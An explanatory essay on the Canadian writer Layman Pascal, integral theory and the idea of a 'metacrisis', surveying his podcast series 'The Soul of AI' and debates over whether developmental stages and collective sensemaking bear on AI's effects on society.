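# Layman Pascal on artificial intelligence and the metacrisis

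## Who is Layman Pascal, and what is the metacrisis?

Layman Pascal is a Canadian writer, podcast host and former meditation and yoga teacher who works on spirituality, culture and human development. He belongs to a loose network of authors, many of them outside universities, who think that ecological damage, political breakdown, mental distress and the dangers of new technology share causes. They call this shared condition the metacrisis. They treat artificial intelligence as one danger among several, which is a different starting point from technical alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend and checking that they do.

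### Pascal's work

Pascal grew up on islands in the Pacific Northwest, attended the University of Victoria, and taught meditation and yoga in Japan, Norway, Canada and the Caribbean, according to the speaker's biography in San Diego Integral's *Integral Shamanism vs. the Metacrisis with Layman Pascal*. He and Bruce Alderman host The Integral Stage, a podcast on integral theory and related ideas, whose dialogues include Footnotes2Plato's *Toward an Integral “God”* (2020). Michael Garfield's *Fostering “Prodigies of Uncertainty” with Layman Pascal* lists him as senior editor of Emerge, a website that covers events and ideas in the same circles. The San Diego biography describes him as a liaison between online subcultures, which seems right. Much of his public output is conversation, including the series "The Soul of AI", so a good share of the ideas in that output are other people's.

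*Dispatches from a Time Between Worlds* (Rowson and Pascal, 2021) is an anthology of essays on what might come after postmodern culture. Pascal edited it with Jonathan Rowson, a chess grandmaster who directs Perspectiva, the institute that published it. Pascal also wrote the closing chapter, "The Metamodern Spirit".

Three years later, Pascal (2024) published *Gurdjieff for a Time Between Worlds*, a book on the Armenian spiritual teacher G. I. Gurdjieff. It takes up Gurdjieff's question of what human life on Earth is for. Pascal grants that it may not be fair to ask for a "for" at all, but he argues from an analogy with the body. We can say that a kidney has a function without assuming a divine designer. Organs evolved together, each pushing its own growth while constrained by the rest, and they developed specialised roles as a result. Species in a biosphere also evolved together and live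 off one another's products, so Pascal thinks it reasonable to ask what role the human species has as an "organ" of the whole. The analogy has an obvious weakness. Organs in one body share a genome and survive or die together, so selection can fit them to the whole. Species don't share a fate in this way, and the biosphere leaves no offspring. Pascal admits that the vision has "a poetry" to it. Still, the passage is a good example of how he tries to bring purpose back into the conversation without the supernatural.

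### Integral theory, stages and metamodernism

Most of his vocabulary comes from integral theory, the American writer Ken Wilber's attempt to fit many fields of knowledge and stages of human development into one framework. Its best-known tool is a grid of four quadrants that classifies things as inner or outer and as individual or collective. If a farmer falls into depression after a drought, the despair is inner and individual, while the lost sleep and altered brain chemistry are outer and individual. The village's beliefs about failure are inner and collective, and the rainfall, debts and grain prices are outer and collective. Integral theorists hold that a complete account must include all four.

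The framework also has levels, or developmental stages, which form a proposed sequence of increasingly complex ways in which people or cultures understand the world. Wilber built on the psychologist Jean Piaget's work with children and extended the sequence past ordinary adulthood, from prerational through rational to "transrational" stages. Integral writers often label stages by colour: Orange for a rational, scientific outlook, Green for a pluralist one, and Turquoise for a later one. In Visser and Pascal's *Discussing one of the Most Un-debated Topics in the Integral World*, Frank Visser, a long-standing critic of Wilber, recalls how Wilber would sort biology by colour. An Orange biology stresses the survival of the fittest, a Green one stresses cooperation, and a Turquoise one might stress genes that pass sideways between organisms. Visser found this playful and harmless, but added that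 reductionist methods had produced all the significant discoveries in the field, whatever colour one assigns them. The evidence for such sequences is disputed, and Pascal's own anthology includes a caution from Tom Murray, who argues that growth also carries contradiction and trauma forward and that any theory of development needs room for unlearning.

Metamodernism is a family of ideas about what follows postmodernism, and people use the word differently in art criticism, politics and spirituality. Hanzi Freinacht, a partly fictional author who contributed to the anthology, counts six senses, including a phase of culture, a stage of society, a stage of personal development and a movement with a political project. In a more concrete example, Lene Rachel Andersen's chapter proposes an economy that takes the best of four "cultural codes" and keeps capitalism as one mechanism among many. Perspectiva's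 page for *Dispatches from a Time Between Worlds* lists the codes as prehistoric indigenous, premodern, modern and postmodern. Andersen's approach differs from that of a modernist, who might have discarded the older codes as backward, and from that of a postmodernist, who might have distrusted the whole ranking.

### What Pascal keeps from Wilber

Pascal's debate with Visser, which Alderman moderated, shows most clearly where Pascal stands on Wilber, his main influence. They debated Eros, Wilber's name for a drive in the cosmos toward greater complexity and consciousness. Visser objects that Wilber offers Eros as a better explanation than Darwinian biology can give, and that it explains nothing, because people had to study bones and stars to learn how wings or heavy elements arose.

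Pascal concedes a good deal. He likes Eros as a poetic reminder of how intricate the world is, and he thinks two stronger versions could in principle become scientific hypotheses. One proposes an unknown energy that organisms exploit. The other proposes a bias in the basic conditions of the universe that makes some evolutionary paths more likely. But he says nobody has yet formulated either in a testable way, and many in the integral community don't want to do the work. He rejects outright any force that enters nature from outside, because he thinks "outside reality" is an empty idea. When Visser pressed him on what any of this would add to evolutionary science, Pascal answered that it would probably add very little, apart from a resonance with other kinds of inquiry.

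He keeps the quadrants as a reminder that organism, relationships and environment all help select among variations. He also keeps the ambition to relate whole fields of knowledge to one another, and compares the theorist's job to a gardener's or custodian's. He even defends reductionism within a single discipline. He thinks science made its great jump when people learned to double-check their reasoning and evidence, and that integral thinkers should bring that rigour to psychology and spirituality instead of looking down on it.

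Visser compared integral theory to a zeppelin, attractive but barely tethered to science or society. Pascal accepted the comparison and called for a version of the theory with better ties to the material sciences and to social critique. He calls his own position "sacred naturalism", a view of nature rich enough to include the spiritual dimensions that Wilber tends to place above nature.

### Polycrisis and metacrisis

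A polycrisis is several crises that happen at once and worsen one another. For example, a drought raises food prices, the high prices bring down a government, and the next government drops the country's climate policy. These crises don't need a common cause. The idea of a metacrisis is the stronger claim that many global crises share underlying causes in culture, institutions and ways of thinking.

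If "polycrisis" is the whole truth, then working on each crisis and the links between them might be enough. But if the metacrisis claim is true, such repairs will keep failing, or new crises will replace the old ones, because whatever produces them remains. Second Renaissance's *Metacrisis* describes three layers: ecological collapse, AI risk and war at the surface, failures of collective action and shared understanding beneath them, and the worldview of modern civilisation at the bottom.

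The idea of a metacrisis is older than the word. The Wider Angle's *Metacrisis*, a history of the term, traces the idea to a 1970 document in which the Club of Rome, a group of scientists and policy figures, wrote of a "meta-system of problems" that no one could solve piece by piece. The earliest use it cites of "meta-crisis" in roughly today's sense is a 2011 paper by David Lane and Sander van der Leeuw, who argued that the financial, energy and climate crises "share a common origin" in the way society organises innovation. UNIL's *The Innovation Society, Sustainability, and ICT*, a University of Lausanne summary of Lane's research project, describes the proposed mechanism. New artifacts change how people organise themselves, the new organisation creates new needs, and those needs lead to more artifacts, in a cycle that also damages the environment and society. This explanation is fairly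 economic and has no spiritual content.

The word gained its inner dimension in 2015, in an anthology that grew out of meetings between followers of Wilber and of the philosopher Roy Bhaskar. Its editors preferred "metacrisis" to "polycrisis" because they wanted to include how people interpret and respond to crises, as well as the crises themselves. This distinction is separate from the one about common roots, because entangled inner and outer crises with no single source would still meet the 2015 definition. The Wider Angle asks whether such broad definitions still differ from polycrisis. Nicholas Hedlund, one of the anthology's editors, replies that the inner factors set the metacrisis apart. That is a fair answer about scope, but it doesn't settle whether the crises share a root.

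### Three influential versions

Daniel Schmachtenberger, whose video interviews have brought the term its largest audience, looks for what he calls generator functions, structures that keep producing different kinds of catastrophic risk. One is perverse economic incentives. Another is the multipolar trap, in which each party acts sensibly on its own but the combined result is one that none of them would have chosen. No country wants a hotter climate, but a country that cuts emissions alone pays for it while its rivals gain, so emissions continue. Schmachtenberger borrowed the term "multipolar trap" from Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", which describes competitions where anyone who sacrifices some other value for an advantage prospers, until everyone has made the same sacrifice and nobody is ahead.

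Schmachtenberger thinks that if this goes on, the two likely futures are catastrophe and authoritarian control strong enough to prevent it. His "third attractor" is a future that avoids both. In the study of complex systems, an attractor is a state toward which a system tends to settle, so the third attractor would have to be a civilisation wise and coordinated enough that competition would not erode it again.

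In *Tasting the Pickle*, Rowson (2021) starts from experience and separates the climate emergency, which calls for immediate action, from the political and economic crisis, which calls for a change of system. Beneath both he finds socio-emotional, educational, epistemic and spiritual meta-crises, which raise the question of who is supposed to act and with what sensibility. One of his ten illustrations is that people talk about what "we" must do about the climate when no global "we" exists to do it. Pascal and others commented on drafts.

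Among those who use the term, Rowson is also its most useful critic. In Sloww's *A Crisis of Crises*, a collection of definitions, he calls the metacrisis "the underlying crisis driving a multitude of crises", but he doubts that the language helps, since so many things in the world are going well. In Perspectiva's *How to Think About the Meta-Crisis without Getting Too Excited*, he argues that we need the idea but should use it without becoming too attached to the word.

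For Zachary Stein, a philosopher of education, the metacrisis is a failure in how one generation prepares the next. Stein (2019), in *Education is the Metacrisis*, has a homely example. A hiker who loses the map has a crisis. The hiker who then panics, decides that camp must be *that* way and starts running has a metacrisis, and it is in the head. Stein divides the social equivalent into four, each with its own question:

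- **Sensemaking:** what is the case? Experts and ordinary people alike struggle to say true things about a world that has outgrown their understanding.
- **Capability:** how can it be done? Too few people can solve the problems that their jobs and institutions present.
- **Legitimacy:** who should do it? Authorities no longer give convincing reasons to trust them.
- **Meaning:** why do it? People doubt that their lives, or truth and goodness, have a point.

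Stein insists that the four crises can only be solved together. Schools that train scientists without giving them a sense of purpose address the capability crisis but worsen the meaning crisis.

### Inner causes or outer ones?

Almost all writers on the metacrisis agree that it has both inner and outer causes, but they disagree about which has to change first. Stein and most of Rowson's essay belong to the inner camp, which puts psychology, culture and worldview first. Rufus Pollock and Rosie Bell, for instance, trace both climate breakdown and runaway AI to modern beliefs in human separateness from nature, rational individualism and material progress. Schmachtenberger belongs to the outer camp, which starts from incentives and physical limits. Nate Hagens, a former Wall Street financier, describes the world economy as a "superorganism" that converts as much energy as it can into goods and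 status, using a supply of fossil fuel that can't last.

Schmachtenberger argues against putting culture first because if one AI company becomes wise and cautious, a faster, less scrupulous rival will take its market, leaving the outcome unchanged. Rowson's answer draws on Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources without ruining them, and he argues that such traps have emotional and educational roots that people can work on. Ostrom's work shows that these traps can be escaped. But her best-known cases are fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, whose users could watch and punish one another, and those conditions are very different from competition between companies or states. On the present evidence, the outer camp has the stronger argument, at least about what to fix first.

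### The version Pascal uses

Pascal's short public descriptions of the metacrisis are loose. The notice for his San Diego talk refers to humanity's "accelerating and overlapping crises", and the biography that Garfield prints refers to "accelerating and converging" ones. Taken literally, these phrases describe a polycrisis. Daniel Thorson, who hosted Emerge's podcast, similarly defined the meta-crisis as multiple overlapping and interconnected crises.

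Judging by the remedies he recommends, Pascal is closest to the inner camp, near Rowson and Stein. In his San Diego talk, he proposes adding "shamanic" qualities to developmental approaches, including embodiment, altered states, sacred community and attention to nonhuman intelligences, in forms that go beyond rational thought rather than regress from it. Perspectiva's summary of his chapter in the anthology ends with the line "Only a renaissance can solve a metacrisis." However, he also wants an integral theory with better social and economic grounding, which fits that camp somewhat less well.

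Emerge's *Second Renaissance Conference* (2025), a notice dated 26 November, explains the metacrisis in the first person. Its writer likes Hagens's contrast between a polycrisis, which is a bunch of problems, and a metacrisis, which is a predicament, and asks what "common drivers" keep re-creating the predicament. Pascal edits the site and may well have written the notice, but the byline is simply "emerge", so it is weak evidence of Pascal's view. Hagens is also an odd authority on the metacrisis, because he isn't much attached to the word and uses it to mean the collision between a fossil-fuelled economy and the planet's physical limits.

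## What has Pascal said about AI, and how does it enter the metacrisis?

Pascal's main public work on AI is "The Soul of AI", an interview series he began on The Integral Stage in 2023, which ran to at least twelve episodes. His guests disagree about nearly everything, including whether the machines are intelligent at all, and Pascal's own position is hard to determine.

### The questions behind the series

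The hosts of The Integral Stage gave AI its own series, instead of covering it in their long-running series Love the System, because large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had developed so quickly over the previous six months. In their standing introduction, which accompanies *THE SOUL OF A.I. #2*, they say that it may be too early to tell, but that it feels like the cusp of "an epochal change". They ask how people can keep their psychological and spiritual health through such a change, how living and non-living intelligences can merge ethically and wisely, and what wisdom the integral, metamodern and spiritual communities can offer.

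The question about health covers harms that occur even when a system works as its makers intended. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night and stops calling friends may be worse off even though the chatbot never malfunctions. The question about merging presupposes that there is an intelligence on the machine's side and that some kind of merger is coming, so that only the manner is left to decide. The answer to the question of what the podcast's audience can contribute might be "not much". To show otherwise, these communities would have to offer something that engineers, regulators and ordinary psychologists don't already have.

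The three questions emphasize psychology, spirit and community, which fits Pascal's general leaning toward the inner side of the metacrisis, although the introduction is written as "we" and isn't a personal statement. None of the questions is about who owns the systems or why companies race to build them, which is probably where Schmachtenberger would have started.

### Artificial wisdom, or a hard "no"

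Pascal's first guest was Soryu Forall, a Zen monk and head teacher at the Monastic Academy in Vermont. In The Integral Stage's *THE SOUL OF A.I. #1 "Cyborgregores & Artificial Wisdom" w/ Soryu Forall*, Forall describes an emerging and fanatical religion of "data-ism". The historian Yuval Noah Harari had popularised the word for the belief that the universe consists of flows of data and that a thing's worth depends on what it adds to them. Forall thinks this religion compels people to summon a digital superintelligence, or a deity, whatever the consequences, and that the attempt could destroy civilisation.

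The episode's description credits two further ideas to host and guest together. One is the "cyborgregore". In occult writing, an egregore is a group mind that a community creates through shared attention and that then influences its members, so a cyborgregore is presumably a group mind made of people and machines. The idea doesn't require a belief in spirits. For example, people on a social network post whatever wins attention, the ranking software learns from their behaviour, and outrage spreads across the network without the users or the company having planned it.

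The other shared idea is Artificial Wisdom, a system that would temper, balance and direct AI. This is appealing if intelligence means skill at reaching goals and wisdom means judgement about which goals are worth reaching. But someone would have to decide what counts as wise, and contemplative traditions differ on that. Forall was head monk at a monastery in India and led protests there against the caste system. The monastery belonged to a Buddhist movement that equates spiritual training with social engagement and economic justice. A system that learned wisdom from him would give different advice from one that learned it from a tradition of withdrawal from politics. A company in a race also has little commercial reason to install a system that might advise it to stop.

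In the series' published descriptions, these two ideas come closest to a view of AI that Pascal helped to develop. Exploring them with a guest does not show that he endorses them.

In the next episode, Pascal spoke with Jill Nephew, an engineer who had written models of protein folding, drug binding and atmospheric pollution. Nephew rejects most of what was taken seriously in the first episode. She argues that language models have no emergent properties, latent intelligence or spark of consciousness, that they offer nothing "nutritious" to the human spirit or to society, and that they can't be the basis of a wisdom culture. She regards their developers as illusionists out for profit, and she wants people to refuse the technology outright. She also has a stake in the matter, because she founded Inqwire, whose software is supposed to strengthen people's own ability to make sense of things,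 and so was arguing against a rival approach.

Forall and Nephew give incompatible accounts of the people who build AI. A change in financial incentives might stop the builders if they are illusionists who want money, but not if they are believers, who would go on for the sake of the deity. A large company can employ both kinds of people. The published description of Nephew's episode includes her case but none of Pascal's replies, so it doesn't show which account he found more convincing.

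### Nephew's claim in late 2026

"Emergent" has a technical meaning that makes part of Nephew's claim more reasonable than it may sound. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the apparent jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is *p*⁵, which is about 3% when *p* is 0.5 and about 59% when *p* is 0.9. Steady improvement on individual digits can therefore look like a sudden jump on a test that gives credit only for fully correct answers.

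So one can doubt the leaps without doubting the ability, since the model with the higher *p* really is better at arithmetic. Nephew's stronger claim, that there is no intelligence there at all, has not held up over the past three years. Language models now write long programs that run, and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Smoke and mirrors can't explain those proofs, because fluent prose doesn't get an invalid step past the checker.

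Proofs don't bear either way on her separate claim about consciousness. Whether the technology is "nutritious" is harder to judge. If a model helps a doctor find the right diagnosis, the patient seems to benefit. But a student who has a model write every essay may hand in better work and understand less. Nephew's complaint would be stronger if it were based on cases like the student's, because one could then grant that the machines are capable and still question what people get out of them.

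### Spirits, stories and generalists

Tada Hozumi, another guest, proposes techno-animism. Animists treat animals, rivers or places as beings that people have relationships with and obligations to, and techno-animism extends that attitude to machines. This is nearly the reverse of Nephew's position, but the two conflict less than they seem to. On some accounts of animism, treating a river as a relative is a way of behaving toward it and requires no theory of what goes on inside it. An animist of this kind could accept everything Nephew says about consciousness and still think people should treat a language model with respect.

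Chatbots differ from rivers in that a company owns them and may profit from every hour a lonely customer spends with them. Any techno-animist ethic would therefore need to address the company as well as the machine. The proposal fits Pascal's interest in nonhuman intelligences, which he included among the "shamanic" qualities in his San Diego talk, but that doesn't show that he accepts it.

In The Integral Stage's *SOUL OF A.I. #9 w/ David Swedlow*, Pascal talks with a coach who leads Circling, a group practice in which people attend closely to one another's experience as they speak. The two try to find a way between the usual utopian and dystopian stories about AI. They reason that since even experts have to speculate, everyone has some responsibility to think the issues through carefully and creatively. That is sensible advice for a parent, a teacher or a voter, but it is less useful to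 someone who wants to know whether a particular laboratory should train a particular model, and who also needs facts that careful thought can't supply.

Lee Chazen's episode makes a case for artists and generalists. The usual argument for generalists is that machines take over narrow, well-defined tasks first, which leaves people to connect fields and decide what is worth doing. Language models fit this argument poorly because they are generalists themselves. A model that can discuss contract law, organic chemistry and Persian poetry has more breadth than any person. The case for human generalists now has to rest on something else, perhaps on taste or on having a personal stake in the answers.

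Pascal also brought in the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and the businessman and podcaster Jim Rutt, among others. The range is a strength of the series, but one can't infer Pascal's own opinion from his choice of guests, because no consistent opinion would fit them all.

### Pascal's later conversations and writing

Pascal's conversation with Garfield came out in early 2026, about a year after they recorded it. They discussed how humanity's relationship to the future is changing, how to handle "intense peculiarity", and what societies gain from "shamanoid" personalities and other useful oddballs. They also discussed a wartime-style mobilisation on behalf of what they call "The Big Us". Garfield does not list AI among the topics. It comes up in his reading list, which includes Pascal's interview with Chazen and four of Pascal's Substack posts: "The MetaModern Business Bureau", "Apocalyptarians",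 "The Society of Partial Deterritorialization" and "The Two-Handed Demons".

The interest in useful oddballs has something in common with Chazen's defence of artists. If the future is strange, a society that has trained everyone for the same few predictable jobs will be badly prepared for it, and people with unusual minds may notice things that others miss. One can easily apply this argument to AI, but we can only guess whether Pascal would.

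Pascal's newsletter is a likely place to find a direct statement about AI. Its entry in the Reletter newsletter directory, *Layman Pascal*, counts 153 issues and reproduces his list of subjects, which includes nonduality, metamodernism, new shamanism, the future of religion and "meta-progressive politics", but not AI. Pascal adds that he usually answers questions "through a decoy topic", so neither the list nor the post titles are a reliable guide to what he discusses. In a post called "Liars, Seducers & Charismatics", he considers how people become more complex and intelligent about deception by learning to doubt their own feelings, morals and cultural norms. Learning this would be useful when dealing with persuasive chatbots, though he doesn't make that connection in his summary of the post.

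### Three places for AI

AI could enter the metacrisis in at least three ways, and each calls for a different response. It could be one crisis among many, like climate change and war, in which case good regulation might deal with it, as treaties have dealt with some pollutants. It could make the other crises worse, in which case it deserves priority, because every other problem gets harder while it continues. Or it could be a product of the same causes that produce the others. If so, regulation would only delay the danger, and the same culture and institutions would go on to build the next dangerous technology.

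Schmachtenberger and Hagens (2023) discussed AI as an amplifier in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, the same year Pascal began his series. They asked how AI adds to existing risks and accelerates "the entire dynamic of the metacrisis", and whether it might instead help create a more stable system. AI could do both. For example, a model that helps a laboratory design a cheaper solar panel can also help an oil company find and drain a field that was previously too expensive to exploit. The effect on the climate depends on who has more money and more reason to use the model.

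The views of Pascal's guests can be used to support the third reading. Forall traces the drive to build superintelligence to a religion of data, and Nephew traces the industry's claims to the profit motive. Either could also be a cause of other crises. Lane's cycle of artifacts and needs would also fit this reading.

Pascal doesn't choose between the three in the series' introduction or the descriptions of these episodes, and the introduction doesn't use the word "metacrisis". Its description of an epochal change and the decision to move AI out of Love the System both suggest that AI is something larger than another item on a list. But the hosts explain that decision by the speed of the technology, and don't mention AI's effect on other crises or a shared cause. They write of AI's "promise" as well as its peril, and of opportunities as well as challenges, which suggests that they don't see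 it as merely a symptom of civilisational failure.

The third reading seems to fit his wider work best. Someone who thinks that only a renaissance can solve a metacrisis should expect a culture without a renaissance to build AI badly. This is an inference, and a different one is possible. An unsigned profile on Kosmic Garden, a website of notes on people and ideas, describes Pascal as seeing the present moment as a new kind of reality to "become indigenous to", not a crisis to solve. If that is accurate, AI might be part of the reality people now have to learn to live in. However, the profile is someone else's paraphrase and doesn't mention AI.

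The second and third readings are compatible, since a technology can result from bad incentives and then strengthen them. The amplifier reading is the easier of the two to defend, because it only requires that AI makes people and organisations better at pursuing their existing aims, and that some of those aims are harmful. The crises don't need to share a cause. On this reading, Pascal's interest in psychological and spiritual health has a practical point, because what AI amplifies depends partly on what people want from it.

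## Why would developmental stages and collective sensemaking matter for AI?

If AI amplifies what people already want, safety depends partly on how well they understand what they are doing. Pascal's circle builds two arguments on this idea, one about the maturity of people and cultures and one about collective sensemaking, which is how a group forms a shared picture of its situation that is accurate enough to act on.

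### The developmental argument

Laid out in steps, the argument about maturity runs roughly like this:

1. People and cultures differ in how much complexity they can handle, and these differences form a sequence of stages.
2. AI makes the world more complex and mistakes more costly.
3. When a situation is too complex for the people in it, they handle it badly, even if their tools work as designed.
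4. So the safe use of AI depends on human development as well as on the machine.

Pascal works with developmental stages, and Garfield's biography of him mentions "coaxial developmental stage theories" without explaining them. He comes closest to the claim about overload in *Metamodern wisdom about religion now*, a COVID-era conversation on Voices with Vervaeke. He told John Vervaeke that modern institutions can't handle accumulating dangers and surprises, such as a pandemic or an asteroid strike. He also said that people under stress fall back on a simpler framework that once worked, which he considers natural when they have nothing better. He was impatient with politicians who offer moderate repairs, saying that you don't yet have a plan if you're bailing out a boat more slowly than it fills.

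He wasn't talking about AI there. People in his circle often claim that AI raises the complexity and the stakes, and Alderman and Corey deVos argue this at length in a series on AI for Integral Life, a media company built around Wilber's ideas. DeVos calls AI an "ontological shock", a shift in the ground of reality, and compares it to the atomic bomb and to the discovery that the universe is far older than the Bible suggests. The four-step argument is therefore a reconstruction from several people's statements.

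The main objection is that people routinely use dangerous technology safely without being especially mature. Flying became safe because of better aircraft, checklists, accident investigations and air traffic control, not because airlines selected pilots by their stage of development. Good institutions let ordinary people run systems that none of them fully understands. One reply is that somebody had to build those institutions, and that it took decades and many crashes, which AI may not allow. I think this reply works, but it narrows the argument a lot. The judgment of the fairly small number of people who run the companies and write the laws then matters most, and raising the maturity of whole cultures is a slow way to reach them.

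### Can AI help people develop?

Fionn Wright, one of Pascal's guests, proposes a developmental ecosystem that AI would support. Suppose a manager blames every conflict on the same colleague. A chatbot in such a system could notice the pattern and ask how the colleague would tell the story. A good coach would do the same, but most people can't afford one.

A participant in *Ontological Shock*, a discussion thread on Integral Life's forum, offers a theory that would support this hope. The participant argues that new communication technologies made each new stage of culture possible: writing led to traditional, mythic societies, the printing press to rational ones, and broadcasting to pluralist ones, and the internet is now helping an integrative stage to form. An individual can be ahead of the culture. Somebody in ancient Egypt must have reasoned quite well to organise the building of a pyramid,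 but there were few rational books or schools to help others reach the same level. If the theory is right, AI could raise the level that ordinary people can reach. But such a history is easy to fit after the fact, and printing also spread irrational ideas, including through manuals for witch-hunters.

*Explore every episode of the podcast The Integral Stage Expanded Universe (ISEU)* describes a December 2023 conversation in which Pascal and Cris Beasley, an artist and AI entrepreneur, considered whether AI might take over the "synthesizing intelligence" of leading thinkers, and what would be left for people to develop and do. This possibility is especially awkward for integral theorists, because their work is to relate whole fields of knowledge to one another, and they regard doing so as a sign of a late developmental stage.

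Robb Smith, deVos's boss at Integral Life, said on deVos and Alderman's show, "I don't know how to add value at this moment," and added that he had never said that before in his life. He expects AI to produce the new insights, but he also expects people to still want to work out their own views, since nobody wants to be handed a perspective, whether by a spouse or by a superintelligence.

Smith's answer depends on why synthesis is valuable. If it's valuable for its results, a model that produces them on demand leaves human synthesisers little to do. But if the value comes from how the effort changes a person, reading a model's synthesis won't help much, just as reading a training plan doesn't make you fit. Beasley and Pascal also discussed the difference between artificial and augmented intelligence, which here roughly means a machine that does the work versus one that helps you do it.

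An experiment with school mathematics shows how much that difference matters. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports on nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam that they took without help. Another group used a version that gave hints from teachers instead of answers. They scored 127% better in practice, but did about as well on the exam as students who had practised without AI. A few sessions of mathematics are very different from growth towards adult maturity, but Wright's ecosystem would have to help people develop, not only avoid harming them.

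### What do studies of adult stages show?

The best-studied measure of adult stages is a sentence completion test by the psychologist Jane Loevinger. People finish 36 openings such as "Rules are...", and trained raters assign each answer to a level. The test seems to measure more than intelligence. In *Intelligence and Maturity*, Lawrence Cohn and Michiel Westenberg (2004) pooled 42 studies with 5,648 participants and found average correlations with intelligence between 0.20 and 0.34, which means the two share only about 4% to 12% of their variation. In nearly all the studies that controlled for intelligence, the test scores still predicted other things about people.

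So the test does seem to measure something real, but this supports integral theory less than it may appear to. Wilber's colour-coded stages are different from Loevinger's levels, and few people score at the top of her scale, where integral writers place most of their hopes.

Language models make developmental tests harder to interpret. Smith said that his group had tested AI repeatedly to track its "verticality", meaning its height on the developmental ladder. But a model trained on writing by mature people can presumably write mature sentences. If it scores high, either the model has matured or the test partly measures writing style. People can learn that style too, especially if they have read the theory.

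There is little evidence that people at later stages make better decisions. The most striking result comes from David Rooke and William Torbert's *Organizational Transformation as a Function of CEO's Developmental Stage* (1998), which followed ten organisations through long programmes of change. The five chief executives who scored at a late stage oversaw 15 successful transformations in total, while the other five oversaw none. But ten cases is very few, and Torbert had helped develop the framework for ranking the executives. He and Rooke also judged the organisations' progress by his own theory of organisational stages, so the measures of leadership and success were not independent.

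A study of American politics before the Civil War is less favourable to the developmental argument. In *The Slavery Debate in Antebellum America*, Philip Tetlock, David Armor and Randall Peterson (1994) scored political statements for integrative complexity, which is how far a speaker recognises several perspectives and connects them. Politicians in the middle, who would tolerate slavery where it already existed, scored higher than the abolitionists, even though the abolitionists were right. Integrative complexity isn't a developmental stage, but it's close to the ability that the developmental argument relies on. I take this as good evidence that people can handle complexity well and still choose badly.

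### Do stage rankings flatter the people who make them?

DeVos opened his series by ranking other people's views of AI by developmental level. He put predictions of a technological rapture or human extinction at the mythic level, advice about useful skills somewhat higher, and analyses based on systems and game theory higher still. He hoped his own show would be "aspirationally turquoise", a higher level than any of these, but added that all the views are valid and valuable. Still, we can't use this ranking to judge whether AI could cause human extinction. Some people believe it could for mythic reasons and others because of a technical argument, which has to be examined on its merits.

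Members of the circle have noticed the problem. In P2P Foundation's *Brendan Graham Dempsey on How the Epic of Evolution Continues*, the writer Brendan Graham Dempsey considers indigenous people whose reasoning was plainly rational. Calling their reasoning "modern" invites the charge that modernity is colonising their minds as well, so he would prefer to call it "3D" thinking, wherever it occurs. This avoids naming the level after Europe's history, but he still sorts thinking into levels. Nomali Perera, an integral teacher from Sri Lanka, told Pascal how disappointed she was by the provincialism of Western integralists who profess to care about the whole world.

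In *The Artful Scaling of the Religion that is not a religion*, the first of a series of conversations with Vervaeke and Dempsey that began in November 2021, Pascal says that "we obviously need some kind of elite" to manage different kinds of training and explanation for different people. But he also wants customs that keep the elite humble, and he points to older societies that ritually humiliated their political and religious leaders. This is a better safeguard than asking leaders how mature they are, because it doesn't depend on leaders judging themselves accurately. It's still limited, because they keep their power after the ritual ends.

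### Algorithms and shared judgment

The sensemaking argument starts from spiritual writer Marc Gafni's claim, in his 2021 episode, that manipulative algorithms already damage people's shared judgment. If software shows each of us whatever holds our attention, two neighbours may no longer see the same events, which makes it hard for them to agree on how to respond.

Pascal connects this to personal development. In the 2021 conversation he asks what makes people "conable", and answers that manipulative systems exploit the same weaknesses that wisdom practices try to change. For example, a person who has learned to notice their own outrage should be harder to steer with outrageous posts. He admits that this is complicated, because people often absorbed religion through the same kind of manipulation.

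Experiments with social media give Gafni's claim limited support. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation didn't measurably change. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find hostile political posts in the feeds of 1,256 users of X and moved those posts up or down for ten days. Feelings toward the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. This suggests that AI ranking can improve or worsen how people feel about one another, but the effect is far smaller than a collapse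 of shared judgment.

Chatbots may turn out to be the bigger worry. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

### Better tools for thinking together

Other guests think technology could repair some of this. Welf von Hören argued in 2022 that better tools might support collective sensemaking, and Speaker John Ash discussed new ways of voting and of tracing an AI system's outputs to its training data. Tracing would help people judge a chatbot's claim by its source, as they would a rumour. This is already partly possible. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages in a model's training data that match its output word for word. But a match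 doesn't prove that the model relied on that passage, and an answer can draw on thousands of documents without repeating any of them.

Pascal has asked for smarter voting too, along with a smarter legislature and a smarter market. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed how a majority vote can be more accurate than the individual voters. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because the individual errors mostly cancel out. Now suppose all 101 follow the advice of the same chatbot, which is also right 60% of the time. The majority is then right only 60% of the time. A tool can therefore make a group worse at judging without making any of its members worse. This seems to me the most serious objection to putting AI in the middle of collective sensemaking, and it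 applies even if the AI is honest.

Pascal told Vervaeke that for group inquiry to spread, its practices need a low barrier to entry. He compared them to video games, whose makers work hard to draw players in with a state of flow and a glimpse of another world, and he thinks voting could work that way too. He also warned against mistaking "intersubjective epiphany" for a group's capacity to act. He said people can share a "collective high" and still not solve a problem or change how they live, and that how well a group performs is often somewhat independent of how its members feel.

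Research on this supports him. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave varied tasks to 699 people in small groups. The groups did better when members read one another's emotions well and took turns speaking. Group cohesion and satisfaction didn't predict performance.

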